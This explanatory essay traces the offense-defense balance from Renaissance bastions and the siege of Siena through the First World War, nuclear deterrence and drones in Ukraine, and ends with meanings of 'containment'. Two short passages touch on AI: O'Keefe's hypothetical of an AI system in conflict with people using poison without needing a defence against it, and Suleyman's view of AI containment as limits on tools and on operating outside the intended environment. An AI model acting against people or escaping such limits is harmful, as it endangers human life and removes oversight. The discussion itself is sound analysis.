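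A siege could now last for years. Devereaux, citing the historian Geoffrey Parker, describes the nine-month siege of Breda in 1624 as fairly short and the three-year siege of Ostend, which began in 1601, as fairly long. Spain's army in the Low Countries, perhaps the best in Europe, fought for eighty years without subduing the Dutch, partly because so many Dutch towns had fortifications of this kind.

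The new works were expensive, and they needed far more soldiers than a castle did. McGaha reports that the Papal States dropped a plan for eighteen of them around Rome after learning that one would cost 44,000 ducats. All eighteen would have cost 792,000, over two thirds of the yearly income of Venice, one of the richest states in Italy. Antwerp began to modernise its walls in 1542, and the expense strained its finances so badly that it was less able to defend itself in the religious wars of the 1560s.

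### What Siena could and could not afford

Siena, an independent republic until 1555, is the standard example of a small state that ruined itself by spending on walls. Mangini and Petroff, following Parker, write that the city built new walls against Florence in 1553, had too little money left to hire enough soldiers to defend them, and quickly surrendered. McGaha writes that it could not afford to finish the walls. Pessina, who worked from the city's own records, disagrees with both accounts.

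Siena still had its medieval walls, about 7 kilometres around, when Florentine and papal troops attacked in 1526. The attackers fired their guns from a meadow outside for several days, and the defenders had no heavy guns in place to fire back. The government then hired the architect Baldassarre Peruzzi, who built five bastions between 1527 and 1531 but left the old walls standing between them. The largest bastion cost 2,000 scudi (a gold coin), and the government minted copper coins to help pay for the programme. Building in earth was much cheaper, and a small earthen bastion at Talamone, on the coast, cost 50 scudi.

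Pessina concludes that these sums did not destroy the republic. The treasury's highest known annual spending was 70,000 scudi, in 1529, and the largest bastion cost less than 3 per cent of that. But some of his other figures suggest that the strain was greater than he allows. In 1528 the official who kept the accounts for the walls had about 15,000 scudi available, more than a fifth of the treasury's 1529 spending. When a stretch of wall fell down in 1532, the repairs cost about 300 scudi. The government pardoned several murderers in return for fines to cover the bill, and in 1536 it still owed 125 scudi.

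The final war began after the Sienese drove out Emperor Charles V's garrison in 1552 and allied themselves with France. They started to demolish the citadel that the emperor's officials had built to control them, but stopped when the French pointed out that it protected the weakest part of the walls. In 1553 an imperial army besieged nearby Montalcino but failed to take it. Duke Cosimo de' Medici of Florence then joined the emperor's side. His commander, the marquis of Marignano, tried to take Siena by surprise on the night of 26 January 1554 and, when that failed, began cutting off its food.

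In the same war, Marignano's guns took only two days to overcome Aiola, a fortified villa held by twenty-five gunners and some militia. Siena was a much harder target, but it needed an army outside the walls to keep the roads open. The French commander Piero Strozzi twice marched out to draw the besiegers away and bring in supplies. On 2 August he fought them at Marciano, where each side had some 14,000 infantry, and lost 4,000 men. After that, neither Siena nor France had a force in Tuscany that could break the blockade.

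From October, the French officer Blaise de Monluc held the city with about 1,400 professional soldiers and the town militia. The besieging army eventually numbered 30,000, about twenty-one for each professional soldier in the city. An assault on Christmas night failed. On 11 January 1555, the besiegers fired about 260 shots at the walls before midday, but did no serious damage and stopped.

By March the daily bread ration for civilians had fallen to 9 Sienese ounces, about 250 grams. To save food, the government expelled people who could not help with the defence, such as children and the old. The besiegers would not let them through and the city would not take them back, so they wandered between the lines until they died. History of War's *Siege of Siena, January 1553- April 1555* puts their number at 4,400 and dates the expulsion to February, while Pessina places it in March. The city signed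 its surrender on 17 April, the day the bread ran out. Welsh, in *The cruel siege of Siena*, similarly attributes the surrender to terror and hunger rather than the guns.

Siena's fortifications thus worked, forcing the attackers to commit a far larger force than the defenders. The city still fell because its enemies could outspend it. Siena could barely afford bastions, and could not afford the army needed to keep them supplied. Its ally, the king of France, paid for most of the war. In April 1554 alone, he sent 80,000 scudi, more than Siena's treasury is known to have spent in any whole year. After Marciano he lost interest in Tuscany and sent no more help.

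Siena also bears on a dispute between two historians of Italian fortresses. Thomas Arnold argued that fortresses let small states make up for having few soldiers and little money. David Parrott replied that a fortress is useless without a large field army and uses up the money needed to hire one. Siena held out for almost nine months after losing its field army, longer than Parrott's view would suggest, but it had no means of ending the siege.

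Pessina blames the republic's end on its diplomacy. After the attack on Montalcino failed in 1553, the emperor's agents offered terms that would have kept Siena independent, with Venice and the Pope jointly supervising it for a time. The Sienese and the French expected to win and refused. Of the four republics in Tuscany at the start of the century, only Lucca still existed in 1559. It was a small state too, and Pessina says it survived because it ended its internal quarrels and limited its ambitions.

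### Whether guns made states larger

Historians discuss the wider effects of these changes as the military revolution. Michael Roberts introduced the idea in a 1956 essay. He argued that European armies grew between about 1560 and 1660, that governments had to raise more taxes to pay for them, and that this gave rulers more power over their subjects. Parker moved the starting point back to the early sixteenth century. In a 1988 book, he centred the account on better guns, bastions and larger armies, and used them to explain how western states came to control 84 per cent of the world's land by 1914.

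Economists and sociologists reached related conclusions. Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, tried to explain the nation state because he thought any explanation of Europe's economic growth had to include it. Mangini and Petroff summarise him as arguing that changes in the technology of war gave states a reason to improve their ability to tax. The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up the idea as "war made the state, and the state made war". His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* compares governments to protection rackets that have the advantage of legitimacy.

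These accounts often treat as one two causes that shift the balance in opposite directions. Siege guns made attack easier, and kings who could afford them broke the castles of their own nobles. Bastions made defence strong again, but at a price only large states could pay. If easy attack were the only reason states grew, the recovery of defence should have allowed nobles and towns to break away again, since castles had earlier helped them resist kings. Devereaux argues that the price prevented this, because hardly any noble could afford to build a bastion fortress and fill it with troops. Even Spain went bankrupt eight times between 1557 and 1653, mainly because of its wars. Mumford had likewise thought that the expense helped princes against independent towns.

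The costs affected states differently. Europe had hundreds of small states and principalities in 1500 but only a handful of powerful, centralised states by 1800, a change that Gennaioli and Voth (2012) seek to explain in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*. In their model, the effect of war depends on its cost and on how divided a country is to begin with. As war became more expensive, some rulers built stronger governments and others fell behind.

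Towns might have shared the cost by forming alliances, and Mangini and Petroff explain why that was difficult. Suppose a border fortress would cost 9 units and be worth 5 to each of three cities, one on the border and two inland. The border city would not build it alone, because it would spend 9 to gain 5. If each city paid 3, all would gain. But each inland city would do even better if the others paid, since the fortress would protect it anyway. A state can solve the problem by taxing all three.

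Mangini and Petroff support this with data on fortifications in more than 6,000 European towns and cities. Before gunpowder, the best defences were spread fairly evenly across a territory. Afterwards, fortifications that could resist guns were more common near borders and in places where states were consolidating their control. Nearness to limestone, which makes stone walls cheaper, helped explain where towns built new walls before gunpowder mattered, but not afterwards. They take this as a sign that states were now paying for fortifications and choosing sites for their military value.

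The pattern fits their theory, but other explanations fit it too. Any existing state would want to fortify its borders, whatever had made it large. Limestone may have become less important because builders were using more earth and brick. One of their historical examples also suggests that the problem of sharing costs was older than the siege gun. In the late 1300s, the Hanseatic League, an association of trading cities, defeated Denmark and seized territory in Sweden, then gave it up because its members could not agree on who should pay to defend it.

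Several historians dispute the order of events. Clifford Rogers traced military revolutions back to the Hundred Years War, well before Parker's starting point. The French king Charles VII used guns to recover towns from the English in the 1430s and 1440s, so the use of guns that shocked the Italians in 1494 was half a century old in France. Michael Mallett also found firearms, bastions and heavy infantry tactics in fifteenth-century Italy. An earlier and slower change is harder to call a revolution, though it could still have altered how states developed.

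Jeremy Black and Azar Gat argue instead that political change came first and made larger armies possible. Gat adds that population growth accounts for much of the apparent increase in army size. A French royal army of 500,000 was only about 2.5 per cent of a population of some 20 million. In *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of the economic history of war, Eloranta and Hoffman name new methods of public finance and stronger states as a key part of how Europeans became so effective at fighting. That is compatible with either order, since political change and larger armies could each have encouraged the other.

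John Lynn's work on France weakens Parker's argument that fortresses helped to make armies grow. Late in the seventeenth century, the engineer Vauban built a line of fortresses along the French borders because the crown was short of money and walls were cheaper than troops. Fortification would take only about 17 per cent of the budget and allow the king to keep fewer soldiers.

The other difficulty is that many small states survived long after 1648, as Scott Abramson showed, although the theory predicts that larger neighbours would have absorbed them by then. Mangini and Petroff reply that rich cities could pay for their own walls and so stayed independent for longer. This is plausible, but it changes the prediction from "states grew" to "places that could not pay lost their independence". The Dutch Republic fits the revised prediction better than the original. It was a union of provinces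 and cities that quarrelled over defence, and Delft even stopped The Hague from building walls, but it still held off the much larger Spanish empire.

The evidence supports a link between the cost of war and the growth of states, but it doesn't show that guns or bastions started that growth. Some scholars even think war held back the development of states based on law.

### The same weapon against Chinese walls

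Chinese writers recorded a formula for gunpowder by 1040, and Chinese gunners had cannon by 1128, almost two centuries before guns reached Europe. Yet Chinese city walls were not the first to fail, so the weapon alone did not decide the balance between attack and defence. Devereaux explains why the Chinese walls did not fail first, drawing on Tonio Andrade's book *The Gunpowder Age* (2016).

Chinese builders often made city walls by packing earth in layers until it was very hard and then covering it with stone. Such a wall has to be very thick at the base to stand high. A cannonball might break the stone, but the packed earth behind it absorbed the blow and did not spill out, and no single shot at the base could topple the wall. European castle walls also had a filling between two layers of stone, but it was thin and loose, and it shattered or fell out. Italian engineers who banked earth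 behind brick were adopting a principle that Chinese builders had long used for other reasons.

Catapults may have been one of those reasons. Devereaux says he is no expert on Chinese sieges, but his impression is that Chinese armies used catapults by the dozen or even the hundred, while a medieval European army might struggle to build one. Another reason was that Chinese governments could organise the enormous amount of digging that thick earthen walls required. In China, therefore, a strong state came first, thick walls second and siege guns last, which is nearly the reverse of the order the military revolution thesis proposes for Europe.

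China differed from Europe in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show what European states would have become without cannon. It does show that the advantage of cannon in 1494 depended on the thin masonry walls they were fired at. In Italy that advantage lasted only about thirty years. After that, whether a town could hold out depended largely on who paid for its earthworks, its garrison and any army sent to relieve it.

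## Modern wars and the long record of conflict

Cannon shifted the balance between attack and defence only in some places and for a limited time. Writers on modern war often claim more broadly that the weapons of a period set the balance for every country, and that the balance affects how often countries fight. These two claims need separate tests, since machine guns might help defenders everywhere without making any government more peaceful. The theory still influences policy. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, finds that it underlies worries about a crisis in East Asia and the idea that cyber weapons reward whoever moves first.

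### The cult of the offensive

The best-known evidence for the theory is the outbreak of the First World War. Jervis had noted that Europe's leaders believed in attack although their weapons favoured defence. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) described how widely soldiers, politicians and the public shared this belief. Repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire made crossing open ground deadly. Railways also helped defenders, who could bring reserves by train to a threatened sector and destroy the track as they retreated, while the attackers had to advance on foot.

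Wars in America, South Africa and Manchuria had already shown what these weapons could do, but between 1892 and 1913 every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared in 1912 that his army no longer knew any law but the offensive. Some Belgian officers proposed that their small country attack so that nobody would ignore it.

Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, tried to prove by arithmetic that better firearms help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and Foch left out the protection that trenches give defenders. If cover makes a defender ten times as hard to hit, the defenders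 will hit five attackers for every man they lose.

Van Evera argued that such beliefs cause war. Governments that think conquest is easy are more tempted to expand. They also fear their neighbours more, so they seek allies and territory for protection, and they see more to gain from mobilising or striking first. Suppose a country that mobilises two days early briefly has 1.5 times its rival's strength. This advantage is of little use if an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through, but it could decide the war if an attacker needs only 1.2 times. When conquest seems easy, a government that expects its rival to grow stronger also has more reason to fight now. Van Evera added that governments become more secretive, because an enemy who learns their plans can do them more harm.

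He saw these pressures in the crisis of July 1914. Russia mobilised to get ahead of other countries' mobilisations, and Germany attacked the Belgian fortress city of Liège early, apparently to forestall preparations to defend it.

Jack Snyder, in the same issue of the journal, asked why professional soldiers had misjudged their own weapons. He thought offensive plans suited armies as organisations because such plans justified large budgets and independence from civilians, and let planners decide in advance how the war would go. Civilian leaders might have corrected this bias towards attack, but in Germany they had little control over war plans.

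If Van Evera and Snyder are right, a belief in easy attack helped cause the First World War. The technology of 1914 favoured defence, so their account does not support the idea that technology determines what leaders believe. Van Evera came to regard such mistaken beliefs as a more urgent problem than real advantages for attack, and he conceded in 1998 that their causes were unclear. A theory that began with weapons therefore has to explain why leaders misjudge them.

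Other scholars doubt that the armies were mistaken. Scott Sagan pointed out in 1986 that alliances gave them good reasons to attack. If Russia had stayed behind its own border, Germany could have used almost its whole army against France. Lieber (2007) went further in *The New History of World War I*. Drawing on newer historical work about Germany, he denied that its leaders misjudged modern war, relied on a bold plan for quick victory, or attacked because they feared that their enemies would move first.

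Van Evera's defenders can answer that a general may expect terrible losses and still think attacking is the better choice. But if German leaders understood the risks and accepted them to dominate Europe, their aims explain the war better than any error about machine guns. This dispute matters a great deal because, as Fearon complained, scholars had used the First World War both to develop the theory and to test it.

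### Whether weapons set the balance

Jack Levy found in 1984 that writers used the term "offensive/defensive balance" for several different things: how easy it was to take territory, what particular weapons could do, how many troops an attacker needed, or whether it was better to strike first. Scholars who classified the same period often disagreed about whether attack or defence had the advantage, and Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be very useful.

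Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio addresses part of this complaint, since it defines what to compare for a given pair of countries. But it does not produce one figure for a whole period. In the nineteenth century, armies learned to move much faster, which might have helped attackers, while breech-loading rifles made firepower deadlier, which might have helped defenders. Fearon sees no reliable way to weigh such changes against each other and then add up the results for every pair of countries.

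He also thinks many writers confuse the balance between attack and defence with the balance of power between two countries. Historians commonly say tanks favoured attack in the 1930s, because Germany used them so well. Yet many analysts thought defence had the advantage between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s, when both sides had thousands of tanks. An army that learns to use a new weapon before its rivals becomes stronger, but its rivals may be able to defend themselves with the same weapon once they learn to use it.

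Lieber's 2005 book *War and the Engineers* examined railways, firearms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and concluded that political aims explained decisions to go to war better than beliefs about the balance between attack and defence did. Hitler, for example, invaded Poland months before his generals settled on the armoured attack through the Ardennes that defeated France. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of a collection of essays on the theory, Lieber thought that people classified weapons as offensive or defensive subjectively. The review also reports Richard Betts's objection that the balance had become a "gross megavariable", a term so broad that it obscured the strength and interests of the states involved.

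### Three battles that Biddle chose

The political scientist Stephen Biddle offered a different explanation of why attacks succeed. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises how he grouped earlier explanations. Some analysts compare numbers, using rules of thumb such as that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Others look at technology, as in the familiar story that machine guns helped defenders until tanks helped attackers. Military historians and staff officers pay more attention to tactics, training and leadership. Biddle found no good evidence for any of these approaches, including the three-to-one rule.

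In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argued that the same technology can have opposite effects depending on how armies use it. Since about 1900, firepower has been so lethal that soldiers in the open do not survive long. Armies that cope well with this use what he calls the modern system. In attack, small groups move between patches of cover while other troops fire to keep the enemy's heads down. In defence, soldiers hide and spread out over a deep area, and commanders hold back reserves to stop attackers who get through.

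Biddle then examined three battles. He chose cases that seemed to favour the theories based on numbers and technology, according to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book.

If technology decided the outcome of offensives, the German offensive of March 1918, Operation Michael, should have failed. Germany had about 190 divisions on the Western Front against nearly 180 Allied ones, although it massed a much larger force than the defenders where it attacked. The Germans had only a handful of tanks, and the defenders had trenches, wire and machine guns. Yet the Germans advanced up to forty miles in two weeks, whereas the British had advanced about seven miles in four and a half months on the Somme in 1916.

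The Germans began with a bombardment of about five hours. Earlier offensives had often opened with several days of shelling, which lost all surprise. Infantry then moved forward in small groups and went around strongpoints. The British had placed too many men near the front, and much of the defensive system behind them was unfinished. But the Germans lost about 240,000 men, outran their supplies and stopped short of Amiens, so a breakthrough of this kind did not make the war easy to win.

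The Germans did, however, have some new technology. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, attributes the return of movement to new tactics combined first with light machine guns and mortars, and later with tanks and aircraft. Still, the light machine gun's role in restoring movement fits poorly with the usual story, in which machine guns made attack impossible.

In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the defence largely held. The British attacked east of Caen in Normandy with three armoured divisions and more than 1,000 tanks, after some 2,000 bombers had struck the German positions. They outnumbered the Germans and controlled the air. In three days they advanced about seven miles and lost several hundred tanks. The German positions were some ten miles deep, with hidden guns in the villages and on the ridge behind, and armour in reserve. British tanks outran the infantry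 who should have cleared those guns. Historians still argue about whether General Montgomery intended a full breakout, but the attack did not achieve one.

These two battles are evidence against the usual account, which would predict stalemate in 1918 and a breakthrough in 1944. The third case, the Gulf War of 1991, is harder to interpret. Some 795,000 Coalition troops defeated the Iraqi army in six weeks and lost about 240 dead, fewer than one in 3,000. Many observers credited precision weapons and thermal sights. Biddle replied that the Iraqis had dug poor positions and failed to post adequate warning troops, which left them exposed to those weapons. The Coalition had both better equipment and better-trained soldiers, so it is impossible to tell from the result alone how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, Biddle ran computer simulations of one tank battle, and American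 losses rose sharply when he corrected the Iraqis' mistakes.

A weakness of Biddle's theory is that analysts can easily judge after a battle that the winner used its forces well, but they must judge this beforehand to predict anything. Biddle himself said that earlier predictions based on tactics and skill had a poor record. Still, his cases make it hard to accept that a new weapon determines the balance between attack and defence for everyone who owns it.

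### Nuclear weapons and missile defence

Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a city but nearly impossible to conquer a country that can retaliate, which is why Jervis likened deterrence to an advantage for defence. The comparison holds only if enough weapons survive a first strike. Fearon gives the example of bombers crowded on exposed airfields, where an enemy could destroy them before they took off. Each side would have a reason to strike first. Putting the same bombs on submarines that the enemy can't find removes that reason.

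A missile shield can bring back the danger of a first strike, because it is far more useful to a side that attacks first than to one that waits. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 200 missiles with one warhead apiece, and A builds a shield that can stop 25 warheads. If A waits and B launches everything, 175 warheads get through. But if A strikes first and destroys nine tenths of B's missiles, B has only 20 left, and the shield can stop all of them.

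B can see this too. In a crisis it may launch early, before it loses its missiles, or it may build more of them in advance. To be sure that 20 warheads reach A even after a first strike, B now needs 450 missiles, because only a tenth of them, 45, would survive and the shield would stop 25. A's 25 interceptors would thus lead B to add 250 missiles. If B instead puts its 200 missiles on submarines that A cannot find, they all survive and 175 get through, so both sides can wait.

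Unlike a shield over cities, interceptors that protect only missile silos support deterrence, because they make a first strike less likely to succeed. A 1972 treaty strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. In 2025, President Trump ordered work on a shield for the whole country, later named the Golden Dome. China and Russia called the plan deeply destabilising in a joint statement.

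Peace among the major powers since 1945 is some of the best evidence for the theory, although the Korean War is an exception in Levy's data. Fearon advises caution about how much of this peace to credit to nuclear weapons. Wars between great powers had already been growing rarer since 1495, and the nineteenth century had two long periods without a serious great-power war, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914. Nuclear weapons may also prevent war by making it more terrible for everyone, rather than by helping defenders. They do not deter every attack on territory. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Neither attacker threatened the other state's survival, so a threat to respond with nuclear weapons was hard to believe.

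### Counting the wars

Counting many wars is one way to avoid arguments about particular cases. Van Evera compared Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789, and concluded that the theory had wide explanatory power. Fearon had already found a problem with the European part of an earlier version of the argument. Van Evera included diplomacy in the balance, so Britain's readiness to oppose any aggressor counted as an advantage for defence. Nearly all the support for the theory came from such diplomacy. Saying that governments fight less when they act to prevent war explains very little and has nothing to do with weapons.

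Fearon proposed judging the balance between attack and defence by how wars between roughly equal opponents go. Defence has the advantage if these wars are long and indecisive, and attack has it if they are short and decisive. He compared two periods in Levy's data on the great powers.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wars with at least one great power** | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
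| **Wars with great powers on both sides** | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| **Median length of wars with at least one great power** | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| **Average battle deaths of the great powers in such wars** | 152,000 | 38,620 |

By this measure, defence had the advantage in the earlier period, when sieges dominated warfare. Frederick the Great thought that the most a prince could hope to gain was a small frontier town, or land that would not repay the cost. Attack had the advantage in the later period, yet great powers fought each other more than three times as often in the earlier one, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

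Fearon's explanation is that when attack is easy, war is also riskier for the ruler who starts it. He illustrates this with a state that cares more about avoiding elimination than about winning everything. It values a share *x* of the region's territory at √*x*, so half the territory is worth about 0.71 and all of it 1.

If war ends in total victory or total defeat with equal chances, fighting is worth (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A quarter of the territory has the same value, since √0.25 = 0.5, so the state would accept any settlement that gave it more than a quarter. If a stalemate that leaves it with half the territory is a third, equally likely outcome, fighting is worth (1 + 0 + 0.71) ÷ 3, or about 0.57, and the state will demand nearly a third of the territory to keep the peace. The possible stalemate makes war less risky, so there are fewer settlements that both sides prefer to war. If the rival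 makes the same calculation, the range of acceptable shares shrinks from between 25 and 75 per cent to between 32 and 68 per cent.

Governments can also become more careful when attack is easy. After Napoleon, European leaders knew what a mass army could do, and Fearon suggests that they may have cooperated to restrain one another because of that danger. In that case, a technology that helped attackers would have led to peace through diplomacy.

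His evidence has limits. Four wars between great powers is a small sample, and the median war of this kind was bloodier in the later period, though the average was not. A change that makes wars more decisive may help attackers and defenders equally, but his measure would wrongly count it as a gain for attack. Some of his other data support the theory. Distance generally makes attack harder, and of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbours or countries less than 150 miles apart by sea. However, neighbours also have more to quarrel about, which could help explain the pattern.

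Later studies used statistical models. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested whether shifts in the balance between attack and defence across the international system went with changes in the number of wars and lesser military disputes. Their results cast doubt on the theory, while the other theories of conflict they tested had important explanatory power. Karen Ruth Adams reached a more favourable result in a study of great powers since 1800. She treated periods dominated by deterrence separately and found that attack and conquest were more common when attack had the advantage.

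The two results may differ because the studies classified periods differently, which is the problem Levy raised. A test of the whole system also provides little evidence about a particular pair of countries.

### Death rates and territory

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued more broadly in 2023 that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes much, even when technology does. He cited deaths in war per head of the world's population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to nuclear weapons in that time. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, yet cyber attacks did not overwhelm the internet. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

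Tabarrok suggested that attackers and defenders are usually the same people. An invader has to defend the territory it captures, and a hacker has to protect his own computers. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore do little for anyone who also has to defend. He concluded that people who expect AI to upset the balance between attack and defence need strong evidence.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replied that death rates do not measure the balance. Wars may be more frequent when attack is easy and longer when defence is easy. For example, two neighbours might fight one trench war in forty years and lose 400,000 people, while two others fight four quick wars in the same period and lose 100,000 in each. The death tolls are equal, though defence had the advantage in the first case and attack in the second.

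O'Keefe thought changes in territory might be a better guide. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, and he was almost certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 per cent. This suggests that strong groups have often absorbed weak ones. But large states also depend on roads, taxes and officials, and in early modern Europe they grew even after bastions had made towns harder to take. How much territory a state controls therefore depends on the balance of power and the skill of its government as well as the balance between attack and defence.

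His other main objection, which does not depend on any measure, is that a temporary advantage is enough to destroy a society, and a later return to equilibrium does not bring it back. He also doubts that Tabarrok's explanation would apply to an AI system in conflict with people. A country that invents a weapon must expect rivals to copy it, so it needs a defence of its own. But an AI system that did not need air or food could use a poison without needing a defence against it. Whether any system could also do without human labour is a separate question, and human wars provide little evidence about it.

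O'Keefe also noticed that the worst peaks on the graph had grown. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several did in each later century. One of his readers suggested that the peaks may have grown because more countries now fight at the same time, with each suffering no more than before. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the country's people but hardly affected the world total, while the two world wars involved much of the planet at once. Tabarrok's long series shows that new weapons did not push deaths steadily upwards, but it does not rule out that attack sometimes gained a decisive advantage over particular people.

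### Drones and the front in Ukraine

In October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Hammes predicted that land warfare would again favour defence. Satellites, drones and other sensors would make movement dangerous. Defenders could watch from prepared positions without giving off signals, while attackers would have to reveal themselves, and large numbers of cheap drones could then strike them. He also expected land-based missiles to push warships further from the coast. He made an exception for the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan attacked with modern weapons and ideas while Armenia defended with twentieth-century ones.

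That war had persuaded many observers that drones favoured attackers. Antonio Calcara and four co-authors disagreed in a 2022 article, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They described air warfare as a long contest between hiding and finding. The drones of the time were slow, needed support from other forces, and were easy to shoot down if the enemy had good air defences and electronic jamming. In the campaigns the article examined in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, drones did best where such defences were weak or badly used.

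The first year of the war in Ukraine largely supported this for large drones. Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktars destroyed Russian vehicles in the opening weeks, but became much less useful once Russia organised its air defences. Small, cheap drones proved more important than the article suggested. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target by video, failed to reach it. Even so, if each drone costs $500 and four in five fail, a hit costs $2,500, far less than an armoured vehicle.

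The front in Ukraine has moved slowly. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research body, calculated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced an average of 15 to 70 metres a day. The British advanced about 80 metres a day on the Somme. Russia took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025 and suffered several hundred thousand casualties. By Fearon's measure, defence had a large advantage.

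Drones are only part of the reason, since both armies also had mines, trenches and artillery, and neither controlled the air. In September 2022 Ukraine recovered thousands of square kilometres around Kharkiv in under two weeks, because Russia had few troops on that part of the front. Ukraine's 2023 offensive in the south made little progress against deep defences. This difference fits Biddle's argument, but small drones also became far more common between the two offensives, so the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the Russian fortifications.

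Drones have helped attackers as well. In 2025 Russian units increasingly used them against supply roads and Ukrainian drone crews. Some of these drones trailed a fibre-optic cable, so radio jamming could not stop them. Ukrainian soldiers who could not get food, ammunition or replacements sometimes had to give up positions that no frontal assault had taken. Russian infantry also slipped through gaps in twos and threes, since larger groups were too easy to see.

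On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones, launched from lorries it had smuggled deep into Russia, to strike bombers on several airfields, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps half of those destroyed. The trenches and minefields at the front in Ukraine did not protect aircraft so far behind it. Hardened shelters might have saved them, or inspectors might have found the drones while the lorries were still on the road.

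## What it means to contain a technology

In June 2025 Ukraine struck Russian bombers with drones carried by lorry. Hardened shelters would have defended the bombers, whereas searching the lorries would have been containment. But writers also use "containment" for a policy of restraining a rival state, for confining a dangerous object inside a building, and for a society's control over how a technology develops and spreads, so an argument that works for one meaning may fail for another.

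### Kennan's containment of a rival

The American diplomat George Kennan made the word "containment" famous in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, an article he published in July 1947 under the name "X". He argued that the Soviet leaders were in no hurry, because they believed capitalism would eventually collapse, and that they pushed outwards wherever they could and withdrew when they met superior force. He therefore recommended "patient but firm and vigilant containment", which meant applying counter-force "at a series of constantly shifting geographical and political points".

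Kennan did not expect containment to go on for ever. The Soviet Union was the weaker side, its people were exhausted, and it had no settled way of replacing its leaders. He asked what would happen if the West held firm for ten or fifteen years, and thought that constant frustration would eventually break up or mellow Soviet power. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, after forty-four years of containment.

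The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked the policy at once. He called it a "strategic monstrosity" and predicted that it would waste American wealth and prestige, Brands recounts in *The Lessons of Containment*. Kennan later complained that he had not meant the idea in the military sense Lippmann gave it, according to *Uncontained*. Some historians doubt this. *Reflections on Kennan's Original Meaning* finds it curious that such a careful writer chose so military a metaphor and waited years to correct the record. The policy soon became more military. In 1950 Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor as the State Department's chief planner, led the drafting of NSC-68, which called for a large build-up of American forces.

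Kennan's policy was a form of containment because it limited where Soviet power could go. But it did so by meeting pressure wherever it appeared, which can take as many resources as defending every target. It is also a poor model for controlling a technology, because Kennan was counting on the people he opposed to lose their resolve or revise their aims. The instructions for making a pathogen will work just as well in forty years. Anyone who wants to hold back a technology for a time therefore needs some other reason to think that waiting will help, such as a vaccine in development.

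### Confinement inside a building

Today people are most likely to hear the word "containment" in connection with nuclear power, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). Most power reactors stand inside a containment building, a thick steel and concrete shell meant to keep radioactive material in if the reactor fails.

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses use several barriers at once. In one common design, researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The pressure inside the suit is higher than in the room, so air flowing out through a small tear keeps germs from getting in. The pressure in the room is lower than in the corridor, so air flows inwards when somebody opens a door. Filters clean the air leaving the building, and staff pass through a disinfectant shower before they take off their suits. The designers assume that suits will tear and doors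 will open, so they make the air leak in the safer direction.

These barriers confine particular samples, but they do not stop another laboratory from growing the same virus or a scientist from publishing a method for making it. To contain a technology, people have to control copies, instructions and skills as well as objects.

### Suleyman's proposal

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, applied the word "containment" to technology in general in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) defines it as the "ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. The book is mainly about AI and synthetic biology, the design and construction of living things.

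In another extract, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), Suleyman says containment usually means guardrails, a mixture of technical, social and legal limits. He warns against imagining a "magic box" that seals a technology away, though he thinks such a drastic step might be necessary for escaped malware or pathogens.

He has since used the word more narrowly. In January 2026 he described containment as setting enforceable limits on what an AI system can do, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026). He argued that containment has to come before alignment, which means making the system's behaviour reflect human values. His examples, in an interview summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, included deciding which tools a system may use and keeping it from operating outside its intended environment. This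 is closer to the virus laboratory than to the book's idea of governing a whole technology. Even if a company confined its own system perfectly, a rival could release a similar one without limits.

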